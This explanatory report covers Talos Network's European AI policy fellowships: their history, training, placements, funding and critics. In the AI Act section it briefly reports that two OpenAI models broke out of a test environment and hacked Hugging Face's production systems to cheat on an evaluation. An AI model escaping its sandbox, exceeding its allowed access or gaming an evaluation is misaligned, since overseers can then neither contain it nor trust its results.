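# Talos Network and its fellowships for careers in European AI policy

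## What is Talos Network, and how did it grow out of Training for Good?

Talos Network is a non-profit organisation that trains people for jobs in European AI policy. AI policy, or AI governance, means the laws, standards and institutions that steer how companies build and use AI. The organisation's main programme, the Talos Fellowship, includes an online course and a week of talks and meetings in Brussels. As part of the fellowship, Talos also pays for some fellows to spend several months at think tanks, international bodies and other employers, many of them in Brussels. According to *Talos Network*, an employer profile on the careers-advice site 80,000 Hours, the organisation aims to reduce the risks from advanced AI by moving talented people into policy careers in Europe.

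In a November 2025 fundraising post, *Support Talos AI policy placements*, Talos Network said the fellowship takes about 50 people a year and projected a budget of €2.5 million for 2026. In a newer job advertisement on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, with a deadline of 16 September 2026, it reported 130 alumni since 2022. It had also piloted a Policy Leaders Programme for people with ten or more years of experience, and was testing an incubator for founders of new AI policy organisations, with a standalone cohort planned for February 2027. These numbers are small, but so is the field, and the EU AI Office, which supervises the most capable AI models sold in Europe, employs a little over 140 people.

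### The AI Act and its enforcement

The AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The part closest to Talos's work covers general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Companies that offer these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Makers of the most advanced models must also take measures against cybersecurity risks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights.

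These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures. Martino Lena places these powers in Articles 91 to 93 in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The office can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

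The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in 2026, did not change that date. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applicants, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. National authorities will do much of the work on high-risk systems, and many governments are behind schedule. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had notified the Commission of their single point of contact for market surveillance, which was due in August 2025.

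The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model makers, took them as a sign that the office expected companies to have used the one-year grace period to prepare (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office already faced a harder case. In July, two OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. In October, Euronews described incidents at AI labs as the first enforcement test of the rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI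 and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

### Why qualified staff are scarce

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for using the EU AI Act's enforcement powers had 36 people days before those powers took effect. The Commission's own figure is slightly higher. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament earlier in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Outsiders think the unit is too small by either count. Eight think tanks asked for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to a short item on a Czech site (AI Founders, *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, 2026). Axel Voss, a German member of the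 Parliament, had earlier wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units alone.

More budget alone would not fill the posts. The most detailed account of the problem is Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from autumn 2025. (Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, grew out of the same charity as Talos, though most of the obstacles in the article are rules or documented facts.) Commission staff must be EU citizens, and there is unwritten pressure to keep some balance among 27 nationalities. Hiring takes several months, long enough for candidates to accept other jobs. Recent postings offered lightly taxed salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, which is good pay in almost any field except AI, where technical staff at the top companies can earn seven figures. Many of the Europeans with the expertise have moved to the United States, London,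 Paris or Amsterdam, and few are in Brussels.

As a result, posts stayed empty. Applications for lead scientific adviser, who would guide the testing of models, closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant in autumn 2025. Mätzler reports that the office has since appointed someone. In autumn 2025 the office had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. It seems to have fallen short, since Virkkunen gives the total as "more than 140". Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no comparable law to enforce, employed around 250 people by August 2025. It started with £100 million, compared with the AI Office's €46.5 million, and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

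A fellowship can help with part of this by getting more people to know the law, know the employers and think of applying. It cannot raise the Commission's pay or speed up its paperwork, and a fellow without an EU passport cannot take a Commission job however good the training. The scarcest people are also technical experts, while Talos mostly prepares people for policy work. The case for Talos therefore depends heavily on the employers around the AI Office, such as think tanks, national governments and international bodies, which advise on the rules or have to carry them out.

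Talos's argument for working in Europe relies on the Brussels effect, the tendency of companies to adopt EU rules worldwide because they want access to the EU market. If that holds for AI, the standards of one understaffed office could become global. In a personal post, *Europe’s current role in the global governance of AI*, the fellowship's director, Chiara Gerosa, asked whether this model was outdated, since the EU exported its data-protection law before AI became a geopolitical issue. She still thought Europe could not understand, regulate or build AI on its own terms without the people to do it. But if her doubt is right, a well-staffed Brussels matters less to the rest of the world than Talos's fundraising suggests.

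### Training for Good's first year

Cillian Crosson, Jan-Willem van Putten and Steve Thompson founded Training for Good in 2021 through Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator for new charities, according to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Training for Good*. They wanted to train people in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and they spent their first year exploring what kind of training those people needed. The fellowship began as one of about seven programmes they tried. In late 2022, Training for Good announced that it had dropped six of them.

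The six were a workshop on planning a policy career, a contest in which ten small teams criticised important ideas within effective altruism, a course in salary negotiation, a course in grantmaking, a bootcamp for would-be founders, and subsidised coaching for 20 leaders and promising individuals. Training for Good openly acknowledged the weak ones. The 35 people on the negotiation course rated their confidence at 2.3 out of 5 beforehand and 3 afterwards, but the charity could not tell whether the course did good on balance, because it might have persuaded some participants to stay in a job and donate when they would have been more useful working on a problem directly. The grantmaking course had about ten participants, most of whom had no money to give away and so never used what they learned. The policy workshop fared better, and former trainees and interns took it over.

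Training for Good kept the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, which had started in June 2022 with 12 fellows. It thought the fellowship was far more valuable than anything else it had tried, and it wanted to "do less and obsess". It expected feedback within about six months, when it would know whether fellows had job offers. It also reasoned that a think tank placement led more directly to a career than a workshop, after which participants still had to find a way in. The work consisted mainly of identifying hard-to-enter careers, arranging placements and vetting candidates. The team believed it was good at partnerships and did not think the work required deep expertise in the careers themselves.

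The evidence behind this choice was thin. Six of the 12 fellows were still in four-month placements when Training for Good wrote its account (its breakdown lists six placements, but its summary gives seven). Four had received help with applications to the Commission and elsewhere, and two were pursuing other goals. When asked if they would recommend the training, the fellows gave it an average of 4.9 out of 5. The charity therefore knew that think tanks would accept its fellows and that the fellows liked the training, but it could not yet know how many would be hired, even though it had praised the format for providing that feedback.

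Training for Good also used the same model for other fellowships. One was the Tarbell Fellowship, a year-long programme for early-career journalists that received more than 950 applications for at most ten places in 2023. A third fellowship was in development but had not been announced.

### From Talos Institute to Talos Network

By December 2023, about 30 people had gone through the EU Tech Policy Fellowship, and Training for Good decided to give it an organisation of its own. It advertised for an executive director and a programme lead to launch "Talos Institute" in 2024. An external evaluation was still under way, but Training for Good had already decided to double the programme to two cohorts a year, based on what it called initial indicators.

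Talos Network is named after the bronze automaton in Greek mythology whose task was to protect Europa from pirates and invaders. According to a footnote, the incoming director was free to propose another name.

Training for Good also raised other possible projects for the director to consider, including advice for people seeking careers in European policy, retreats where people in the field could meet and start new projects, events in Brussels to teach established policymakers about the risks of advanced AI, media work, placements in other fields such as biosecurity, and an in-house research staff that would make Talos a think tank. It endorsed none of these and wrote that it was unclear how promising any of them would be. The ideas that appear most clearly in Talos's later work, an alumni network with regular talks and now the incubator, are the ones closest to the fellowship. In 2026 Talos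 still described its work only as frontier AI governance, meaning the governance of the most advanced models.

The fellowship changed its name some months after the plan. In spring 2024, a call for applications by the forum user cg still used the name "EU Tech Policy Fellowship", though it described the programme as a project of Talos, "an independent talent development organisation". By September, Opportunities for Youth's *Apply Now* (2024), a listing on a site for students and graduates, called it the Talos Fellowship, "previously known as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship". The organisation also changed its own name from Talos Institute to Talos Network.

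Training for Good split into Talos Network and Tarbell, the journalism organisation, each with a budget above $1.5 million in 2024, according to Conrad's funding proposal, *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*. Crosson was still Talos's interim executive director at that point, about a year after the charity had advertised for a permanent one. He was about to leave for Tarbell, and Talos was looking for a chief executive.

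### Leadership, staff and the goals for 2030

David Conrad, who wrote that proposal as Talos's talent lead, appears to have taken over. Happenstance's *David Conrad* lists him as managing director and leader in mid-2026. Software compiled that profile from other web pages, so it is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Conrad also having written the November 2025 fundraising post. It is unclear how the search for a chief executive ended. Conrad is an Australian who worked at Boston Consulting Group and helped run a nationwide chain of pet resorts before moving into AI policy, where he chose to build up the field rather than do policy work himself, as he explained in BlueDot Impact's podcast episode *AI Safety Needs More Generalists*. The board includes Esben Kran, co-director of the AI safety research organisation Apart Research, according to an October 2025 post by ENAIS, a European network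 of AI safety groups.

Conrad's proposal listed a staff of six: Crosson, Gerosa, Conrad himself, a lead for EU tech policy and two people in operations. Without Crosson that leaves five. The total since then is uncertain, though Talos was hiring for the incubator in September 2026.

The same proposal set goals for 2030 that would need a much larger organisation. By then, Talos would have graduated more than 400 fellows, up from 66 when Conrad wrote the proposal, and moved more than 200 people into AI policy careers, at least ten of them into highly significant roles. It would have 15 or more staff, four or five separate fellowship streams, and more than $1 million a year from each of at least five foundations.

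Talos has grown quickly since then, but not quickly enough to reach 400 graduates by 2030. It went from 66 graduates to 130 in under two years. Reaching 400 would take another 270, or roughly 63 a year if "by 2030" means the end of that year and 82 a year if it means the beginning. The fellowship's stated intake is about 50. The goal of 200 career moves looks easier, since it requires only half of the graduates to go into AI policy, and Talos already claims a rate above 70% by its own definition of a career move.

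## How does the fellowship select, train and place people?

People who joined the Talos Fellowship in spring 2026 applied in September or October 2025 and could still be at a host organisation a year later. Talos's call for applications on EU Bubble Jobs, *Talos Network is hiring a Talos Fellow (Trainee)*, scheduled selection for December, an online course from 28 January to 18 March, a summit in Brussels from 21 to 27 March, and placements from April to October. A second call, which closed on 27 April 2026, also included a course, a summit and a placement, according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board.

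### Application and tests

The application form takes up to an hour and asks for a CV and a few short essays. Shortlisted applicants then do a test task of about 90 minutes and an automated interview of about 30 minutes. The next stage is a live interview of up to an hour with a member of the fellowship team, who asks general questions and some about how the applicant would handle situations in tech policy. Talos then makes its offers. Fellows who want a placement may also need to pass an interview with the host. The whole process takes about five hours of an applicant's time and can lead to half a year of paid work.

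Applicants need an undergraduate degree, and many fellows have a master's or a PhD. Talos accepts degrees in any subject but looks particularly for backgrounds in machine learning or public policy. It also strongly prefers EU citizens, who can go on to jobs in the EU institutions. According to Opportunities for Youth, Talos would consider exceptional applicants from outside the EU for the spring 2025 cohort if they had at least three years of relevant experience, but it could not sponsor visas for placements.

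The advertised criteria have become less ideological. In 2022, Training for Good wanted to give people in the effective altruism movement a head start in European policy, and its ideal candidate wanted to do as much good as possible with their career. Talos used no such language in its spring 2026 call, which asked for deep interest in AI, persistence under pressure and clear communication. Talos still cares what its fellows believe, though. In its 2026 advertisement for an incubator lead, it told prospective staff that it looks for "mission-aligned people who take frontier AI risk seriously".

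Mason-Williams (2025) wrote that he was one of 20 fellows chosen from thousands of applicants for spring 2025, in *Israel Mason-Williams*, a post on the website of the doctoral training centre for Safe and Trusted AI. The figure of 20 is believable because Job Alert Goal's *Talos Fellowship 2025 in Europe* (2024), a listing from before the selection, gave a planned intake of 15 to 25, and Conrad expected 35 to 40 fellows across the two cohorts of 2025.

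The claim of "thousands" of applicants lacks similar support. It comes only from Mason-Williams, a fellow, who does not explain where he got the number, and Talos does not seem to have published application numbers. Even 2,000 applicants would mean an acceptance rate of 1%, and about twice as many applications as Tarbell's journalism fellowship received for its first year, when it offered stipends of up to $50,000. Talos could have received that many, since the first form is quick to fill in and interest in AI jobs has grown.

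### What the online course teaches

The course, EU AI Policy Fundamentals, lasts eight weeks. Fellows do a set of readings each week, discuss them with their cohort and hear from guest speakers. They also write a policy brief on a topic of their choice, for publication at the end.

In its 2023 announcement, Training for Good said the course would take about four hours of reading and an hour of discussion a week, plus a guest lecture. Neither 2026 call lists weekly hours, but the workload is probably still similar, because Mason-Williams took the course alongside his PhD.

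The spring 2026 curriculum began with how AI capabilities might develop, which risks they pose to society and what policymakers could do about them. One sample reading was an essay by Helen Toner on unresolved debates about the future of AI. In the second week, fellows compared regulation in the EU, the United States and China, and considered when regulators should set broad principles rather than detailed rules. They then studied the EU's other digital laws, such as the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and in week four, Europe's attempt to build its own AI infrastructure and industry.

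Week five was about geopolitics and national security, including whether export controls work. Week six covered the international organisations, standards bodies, campaign groups and companies that influence AI from outside national governments. Week seven covered growth, jobs and the concentration of economic power. Talos's call describes no topic for the eighth week, which may have been for the policy briefs.

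The programme was rather different at first. Training for Good's *Curriculum TFG Tech Policy Fellowship*, a draft for the 2022 cohort, planned about 60 hours of teaching across the study group and the week in Brussels. The study group would have filled about half of that, at five hours a week for six weeks. The draft gave 36 hours to AI governance, 12 to the workings of the EU and 12 to cybersecurity. The AI part included discriminatory algorithms, recommender systems, artificial general intelligence, military uses, the big American companies and the semiconductor market. The EU part covered how to write policy proposals and used the AI Act, then still a bill, as its example of how the EU makes law.

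Geopolitics and the risks of advanced AI appear in both versions. Industrial policy and the labour market are more prominent now, while discriminatory algorithms and recommender systems do not appear in the 2026 week descriptions. Lessons on how the EU makes law seem to have moved to the Brussels summit. Cybersecurity is also no longer a separate subject, which is harder to defend since the Hugging Face hack of July 2026.

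None of the seven descriptions mentions how the AI Office uses its new enforcement powers, which is a stranger omission. The full reading lists may cover this. If they do not, a fellow could finish the course knowing the debate over AI regulation well but still have a lot to learn before working for a regulator.

### The week in Brussels

Fellows then spend seven days in Brussels. For the spring 2025 cohort, Talos covered travel, accommodation, breakfast and lunch, according to Job Alert Goal.

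Mason-Williams gives the best public description of the week. In Brussels his cohort met people from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and from an organisation he calls the "Centre for Democracy", probably the Center for Democracy and Technology. Speakers also came from the AI Office and its parent department in the Commission, DG Connect. During the earlier online course, the cohort had heard from Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which works on monopoly power, and Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, and had argued about the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as it happened.

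The practical part included workshops on the EU policy cycle, the process through which the EU proposes, adopts and revises its laws. Fellows also practised strategic communication and pitched a new policy of their own. Training for Good ran a similar exercise in 2023, when it held two separate weeks in Brussels and had fellows spend the second developing a policy proposal from the readings. The week ended with drinks on Place du Luxembourg, the square outside the European Parliament where much of the city's policy world socialises. The drinks were arguably part of the training too, because it is hard to meet a dozen people who work on the AI Act without going to Brussels.

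Participants seem to like the programme. Talos Network said in its November 2025 fundraising post that fellows consistently rate the summit as one of the most valuable parts, but it gave no scores. The only published score is the first cohort's 4.9 out of 5, which cg reported on the Effective Altruism Forum. Those fellows gave the rating after the Brussels week, before their placements, so it doesn't measure the quality of the placements. Mason-Williams is just as positive, but he now helps organise Talos events in London and is not a neutral reviewer.

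He then wrote a research paper, *Reproducibility: The New Frontier in AI Governance*, which argues that governments base AI rules on research that is often too weak to support them. It recommends that researchers register their experiments in advance, use proper sample sizes and significance tests, and publish negative results. He presented the paper at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading technical conference. He does not mention a placement and appears to have returned to his PhD, so he is a useful example of what the training alone can lead to.

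### Placements and the hosts

Talos matches fellows with hosts, who may interview them. Fellows on the placement track who do not find a host move to the training track. Training for Good said in 2022 that it matched people by comparing the host's needs with the fellow's skills, consulted both parties, and let the host interview candidates. Hosts had to give each fellow at least one defined task with clear goals and include them in team meetings. Some placements could be remote.

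The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, took three fellows in October 2025. According to the centre's *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*, Thomas van Damme joined the Tech Foresight team to expand its scenarios of how AI might develop. He had previously measured people's resilience to misinformation at the University of Antwerp. Jonathan Jacqueminet, whose background is in economics and public policy, joined the Advanced AI team to work on policy research and outreach. Zoe Kratira, who had a technical background in machine learning, joined the same team to research the overlap between AI safety and EU policy. Talos pays for these placements, which last four to six months.

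The think tank got three extra researchers without paying their stipends, and each fellow got experience and contacts that are hard to find otherwise. Talos reports that many hosts have taken fellows in every cohort since 2022, which shows that the fellows are worth supervising, but not that hosts would pay for them.

Besides the Centre for Future Generations, Talos's list of hosts includes:

- **Think tanks and research groups:** the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Centre for European Policy Studies, the European Policy Centre, The Future Society, Interface, Pour Demain, SaferAI and the Simon Institute
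- **Advocacy organisations:** the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Future of Life Institute and the Open Markets Institute
- **An intergovernmental body:** OECD.AI, the AI policy arm of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development

The list includes no EU institution or national ministry. Talos wants more government placements but says its dependence on one American funder makes these harder to arrange. Some hosts also feature elsewhere in the programme. The Open Markets Institute and the Future of Life Institute supplied speakers to Mason-Williams's cohort, and a Centre for Future Generations paper was a sample reading for spring 2026. This helps fellows get to know possible employers, but it also means they hear a good deal from one part of the Brussels debate, although Talos says past summits have also included policy leads from AI companies and senior officials.

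It is unclear how many fellows get a placement. For 2025, Conrad counted 17 existing think-tank placements and an intake of 40 to 50 fellows a year. Most fellows got a placement if the 17 is per cohort, but fewer than half did if it covers the whole year.

Fellows on the training track receive coaching and career support. The 2022 version offered CV feedback, interview practice, mentors and a stipend for up to one month while fellows applied for jobs at the Commission or in party politics. The 2023 programme kept that stipend, but the calls from 2024 onwards mention a stipend only for placements. In 2026 Talos added an Incubation Track for fellows who want to start an organisation rather than join one, as a first test of its planned incubator.

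### How the design changed from 2022 to 2026

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohorts per year | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Online course | 6 weeks planned, 8 reported | 6 or 7 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Time in Brussels | 1 week | 2 separate weeks | 10 days planned in winter, 7 in summer | 7 days |
| Placement | 3–4 months | About 5 months | 4–6 months | 4–6 months |
| Monthly stipend | €1,250–1,750 | €1,750–2,250 | Up to €2,250 in winter, €2,000 in summer | Paid, amount not given |
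| EU citizenship | Required | Required | Strongly preferred | Strongly preferred |

Training for Good expected more than 30 fellows in 2024 across two cohorts, up from 12 in 2022. It seems to have struggled to decide how long fellows should spend in Brussels. *Applications for EU Tech Policy Fellowship 2024 now open* advertised ten days there for the winter cohort, but a job advertisement that cg posted a few months later listed a five-day summit, from 26 February to 1 March.

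Talos is least transparent about its current stipend. The last published figure was €2,000 a month, for the summer 2024 cohort. Talos now budgets €20,000 for a six-month junior placement, so the stipend can average at most about €3,300 a month. Applicants who have to rent in Brussels would want to know the actual amount before spending five hours on tests.

The looser citizenship rule makes sense if fellows go to think tanks or the OECD, which can hire people the Commission cannot. But without visa sponsorship, it mostly helps people who already have the right to work in Europe.

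### The Policy Leaders Programme

The fellowship was designed for people near the start of their careers. In November 2025, Talos announced a separate programme for people with ten or more years of experience, who could go straight into senior jobs or found organisations. Hosts had told Talos they were short of such people. Talos said it did not know whether experienced fellows would have more impact than junior ones, or have it sooner.

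By mid-2026 the programme had two tracks with different experience requirements, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications* (2026). People with at least eight years of experience could apply for a 12-month placement paying €5,000 a month in Brussels, adjusted for the cost of living elsewhere. People with at least twelve years could take the training track, which is for those who want to bring AI governance into their current job. Both tracks offer mentoring and career coaching. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Policy Leaders Programme* also lists the same monthly pay.

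Senior fellows' pay comes to €60,000 a year, far more than junior fellows get. It may still not attract everyone Talos wants, because it is towards the lower end of what the AI Office has offered in its own job postings and the placement ends after twelve months. It is more than the €50,000 that Talos budgeted for a senior placement in November 2025, so either the pay rose or that budget was too low.

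Participants can do the training alongside a full-time job. They attend an online bootcamp on Thursdays and spend about ten hours a week in total, and Talos reimburses them for a week in Brussels. The autumn 2026 bootcamp ran from 10 September to 22 October, and the summit from 3 to 9 October.

An earlier group had gone through the programme before the September bootcamp. In an advertisement for an incubator lead that was already online by then, Talos Network wrote that the programme was "scaling after a strong first pilot". It did not say how many people took part in the pilot or what made it strong. There is also no public account yet of how the autumn edition went or how many people joined it.

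The October summit was therefore for the Policy Leaders Programme. Fellows from the second 2026 cohort of the main fellowship may have joined some of it, but they had probably already had their own week in Brussels. In 2024, applications closed in April, the course began in July and the summit took place around the start of September. The Centre for Future Generations' 2025 fellows started work in October. On that schedule, the younger fellows from the main fellowship would have been starting their placements just as the senior Policy Leaders group arrived.

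## Who pays for Talos Network, and why does the source of the money matter?

Talos Network gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, an American grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's funds, partly through their foundation, Good Ventures. The fellowship has received about $3.05 million in known grants since 2022, of which about $2.6 million, or 86%, came from Open Philanthropy.

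### The grants

Two funds for effective altruism projects supported the early cohorts. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $69,000 in July 2022, according to *EU Tech Policy Fellowship with ~10 trainees* on Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant records. That is less than $6,000 for each of the 12 fellows. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave another $114,000 the same year, probably for the 2023 cohort, according to Longterm Wiki's *8-month programme helping ambitious graduates to launch EU policy careers*. Training for Good also started with seed money from Charity Entrepreneurship, but the amount is unclear.

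Open Philanthropy then made two grants totalling $461,069, for two cohorts and Training for Good's general running costs. Good Ventures dates these grants to January 2025, which is probably wrong, because by then the fellowship had a new name and Talos was receiving grants under its own name. In December 2023, cg's advertisement for an executive director already described Open Philanthropy as the main funder and said the funding would last until about December 2024. Longterm Wiki dates an Open Philanthropy grant with an almost identical title, for Training for Good's journalism fellowship, to September 2023. The two grants were most likely made around the same time.

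Talos itself received $662,378 from Open Philanthropy for general support in July 2024. Two more general grants, totaling $1,493,840, followed in April 2025. Good Ventures lists them as a continuation of the 2024 support.

Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee and a major donor to AI safety, has also supported Talos. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) listed $123,000 for Talos.

 

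Tallinn's money came from a round in the second half of 2024 in which twelve advisers rated applicants. The six advisers on the main track recommended nothing for Talos but recommended $507,000 for Tarbell. Talos got $64,000 on the advice of a smaller group and $59,000 from an average of all twelve advisers' ratings. On 17 July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published a grant of $129,000 for the fellowship, slightly more than those two amounts combined.

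| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | About $69,000 |
| 2022 | EA Infrastructure Fund | About $114,000 |
| Probably 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $461,069 |
| July 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $662,378 |
| Second half of 2024 | Jaan Tallinn | $123,000 |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,493,840 |
| Published July 2026 | Future of Life Institute | $129,000 |

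Neither Coefficient Giving nor any European foundation seems to have announced a grant to Talos for 2026. That leaves most of this year's income unexplained, since Talos expected previous donors to provide about €2 million of its €2.5 million budget.

### Budgets and unit costs

In its appeal for 2025, Talos Network (2024) put its annual budget at about $2.9 million and planned to support 35 to 40 fellows, or more than $70,000 per fellow. The 2026 budget is about €50,000 for each of 50 fellows, and it also has to cover the Policy Leaders Programme. Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants and Tallinn's money add up to only 56% of the 2025 budget. Talos therefore either spent much less than it planned or had income it has not made public.

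Talos tells donors that €1,000 pays for one fellow to attend the Brussels summit, €20,000 for a six-month junior placement and €50,000 for a twelve-month senior one. These are the costs of adding one more person. If all 50 fellows went to Brussels and did a junior placement, that would cost €1.05 million, well under half the budget. The rest has to pay for staff, teaching and the senior programme. The summit figure is especially low compared with 2024, when Talos put the cost of a whole summit at $60,000, or about $3,000 per fellow for a cohort of 20.

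### Two appeals for other donors

Talos came close to running out of money at the end of 2024. It had funds only until January 2025, and it warned that it might have to pause its work if it could not raise a significant amount within two months. One of its arguments was demand: applications had risen from 32 in 2022 to nearly 1,000 for spring 2025. (That is a better figure than the "thousands" Mason-Williams mentioned, and it implies that about 2% of applicants got in.)

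Conrad's version of the appeal on Manifund, where donors can fund projects directly, raised $0. Open Philanthropy's two grants then arrived in April, so after trying to find other donors, Talos seems to have relied even more on Open Philanthropy.

In November 2025 Talos tried again, seeking €500,000 from new sources for 2026 and hoping to raise €200,000 of that over the giving season. It does not seem to have published the result. The Future of Life Institute's grant is the only new one on record since then, and it would not have met the target alone.

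### The problem with a single American donor

In the November 2025 appeal, Talos Network called its narrow funding "likely the number one impediment" to offering new, high-impact placements. Governments and think tanks can be wary of who pays for an outsider on their staff, and some may have rules against taking people funded entirely by a single US donor. Talos reserved the €200,000 for placements in European government institutions, enough for ten junior placements by its own cost figures.

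Talos was less certain in the list of open questions at the end of the post, where it wrote that early evidence "seems to suggest" that European institutions care about the source of funding, though not for every role. It did not describe that evidence or name an institution that had turned a fellow away. It also said it was unclear whether government placements do more good than think tank ones, although it had earlier called government placements arguably the most valuable it could offer.

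The plan makes sense if a ministry only cares who pays the fellow it takes, because Talos could use the new money for that person. It works less well if the ministry cares who funds Talos as a whole, because even with the full €500,000, previous donors would have covered four-fifths of the budget. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, would also do little to reassure a government worried about American influence.

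Talos has known about this since at least 2023, when Training for Good mentioned contacts with European philanthropists who might give money later. But no European foundation appears among the known grants.

### American money in Brussels

Talos is looking for European donors at a time when American funding has become controversial in Brussels. The city's most influential think tanks get a third of their funding from US sources, according to *The hidden U.S. influence on Europe’s policymaking*, a Follow the Money podcast about its October 2025 investigation. The Good Lobby (2025), which campaigns for more accountable lobbying, put the US funding at at least €115 million out of a total of about €350 million. Google, Microsoft and Meta alone spent more than €7 million on leading think tanks in 2023.

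Blum (2026), in *Think tanks in Brussels*, a paper for the French government's strategy and planning office, attributes the total largely to wholly American organisations such as Carnegie and the German Marshall Fund. In a sample of 21 think tanks that work mainly on European policy, he confirmed about €4 million a year from American donors. That is a minimum, and it is still at least four times the French total. Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants to Talos, which is not a think tank and was not in Blum's sample, were worth about a third of that €4 million.

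Blum writes that an organisation that depends on one funder is easier for that funder to influence and more vulnerable if the money stops. This applies directly to Talos. He thinks the influence is usually indirect, because researchers often choose their own projects before approaching foundations, but more money is available for some subjects than others. Coefficient Giving has paid for a route into Brussels policy that gives particular attention to the risks of advanced AI, and people who worry more about discrimination or surveillance may not have an equivalent. Nobody has shown that Coefficient Giving tells Talos fellows what to write.

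Critics already see signs of this at the regulator. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. He described a contest between that movement's focus on catastrophe and an older AI ethics tradition based on human rights. The links do not show that anyone has enforced the law badly, and the AI Act itself requires makers of the most advanced models to deal with severe risks.

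### The dispute over paid fellows

The closest American equivalent to Talos is the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays fellows to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico investigated Horizon in its 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort, and three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that the fellows would draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation.

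Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme does not pursue particular policies or select people for their views on long-term risk. He said governments should ideally have their own experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists cannot overpower them. Horizon also told the Washington Examiner that host organisations direct the fellows' work (*Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*). A source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of effective altruism.

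The argument about expertise is strong in Brussels, where the AI Office has struggled to hire and technology companies spend €151 million a year on lobbying, according to the figure Blum cites. Talos's whole budget is less than 2% of that. Talos would find it harder to claim neutrality. In its 2024 appeal, it argued that AI governance needs more people because they are necessary for "strong regulation", and it wanted them to care about systemic risks from advanced AI.

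Critics also point to the donors' investments. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), one of the companies that the AI Office is now questioning. Moskovitz has promised to put any returns into philanthropy. Open Philanthropy argued in 2023 that rules for the most advanced models burden companies like Anthropic more than smaller rivals. Raji expected licensing to do the opposite and protect the companies that could afford it. Open Philanthropy's argument looks stronger in Europe, because the AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply only to the most advanced ones, though large companies can also absorb the cost more easily.

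Tarbell, the journalism organisation that split from the same charity, has faced similar complaints. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* objected that Tarbell pays reporters at outlets such as Bloomberg and NBC News with money from donors close to effective altruism. The article named the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund, all of which have also funded Talos. Cillian Crosson answered that fellows and newsrooms have complete autonomy. The newspaper's evidence was mostly a list of topics that many reporters without a Tarbell salary also cover, including deepfakes, chatbots and self-harm, and the energy use of data centres.

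No published criticism seems to mention Talos. It is smaller than Horizon, and its listed hosts are mostly think tanks and campaign groups, where fellows do not draft laws for elected politicians. If Talos gets the government placements it wants, Stretton's objection will apply to it much more directly.

The Future of Life Institute has several roles in this small field. It funds Talos, hosts its fellows and has supplied speakers for its training. It also funds Tarbell, which publishes Transformer. Transformer quoted the institute's head of EU policy on the AI Office's hiring problems and disclosed the connection. Talos publicly names the institute as a host, and the institute publishes its grant to Talos, but neither has said whether the grant can pay for placements at the institute.

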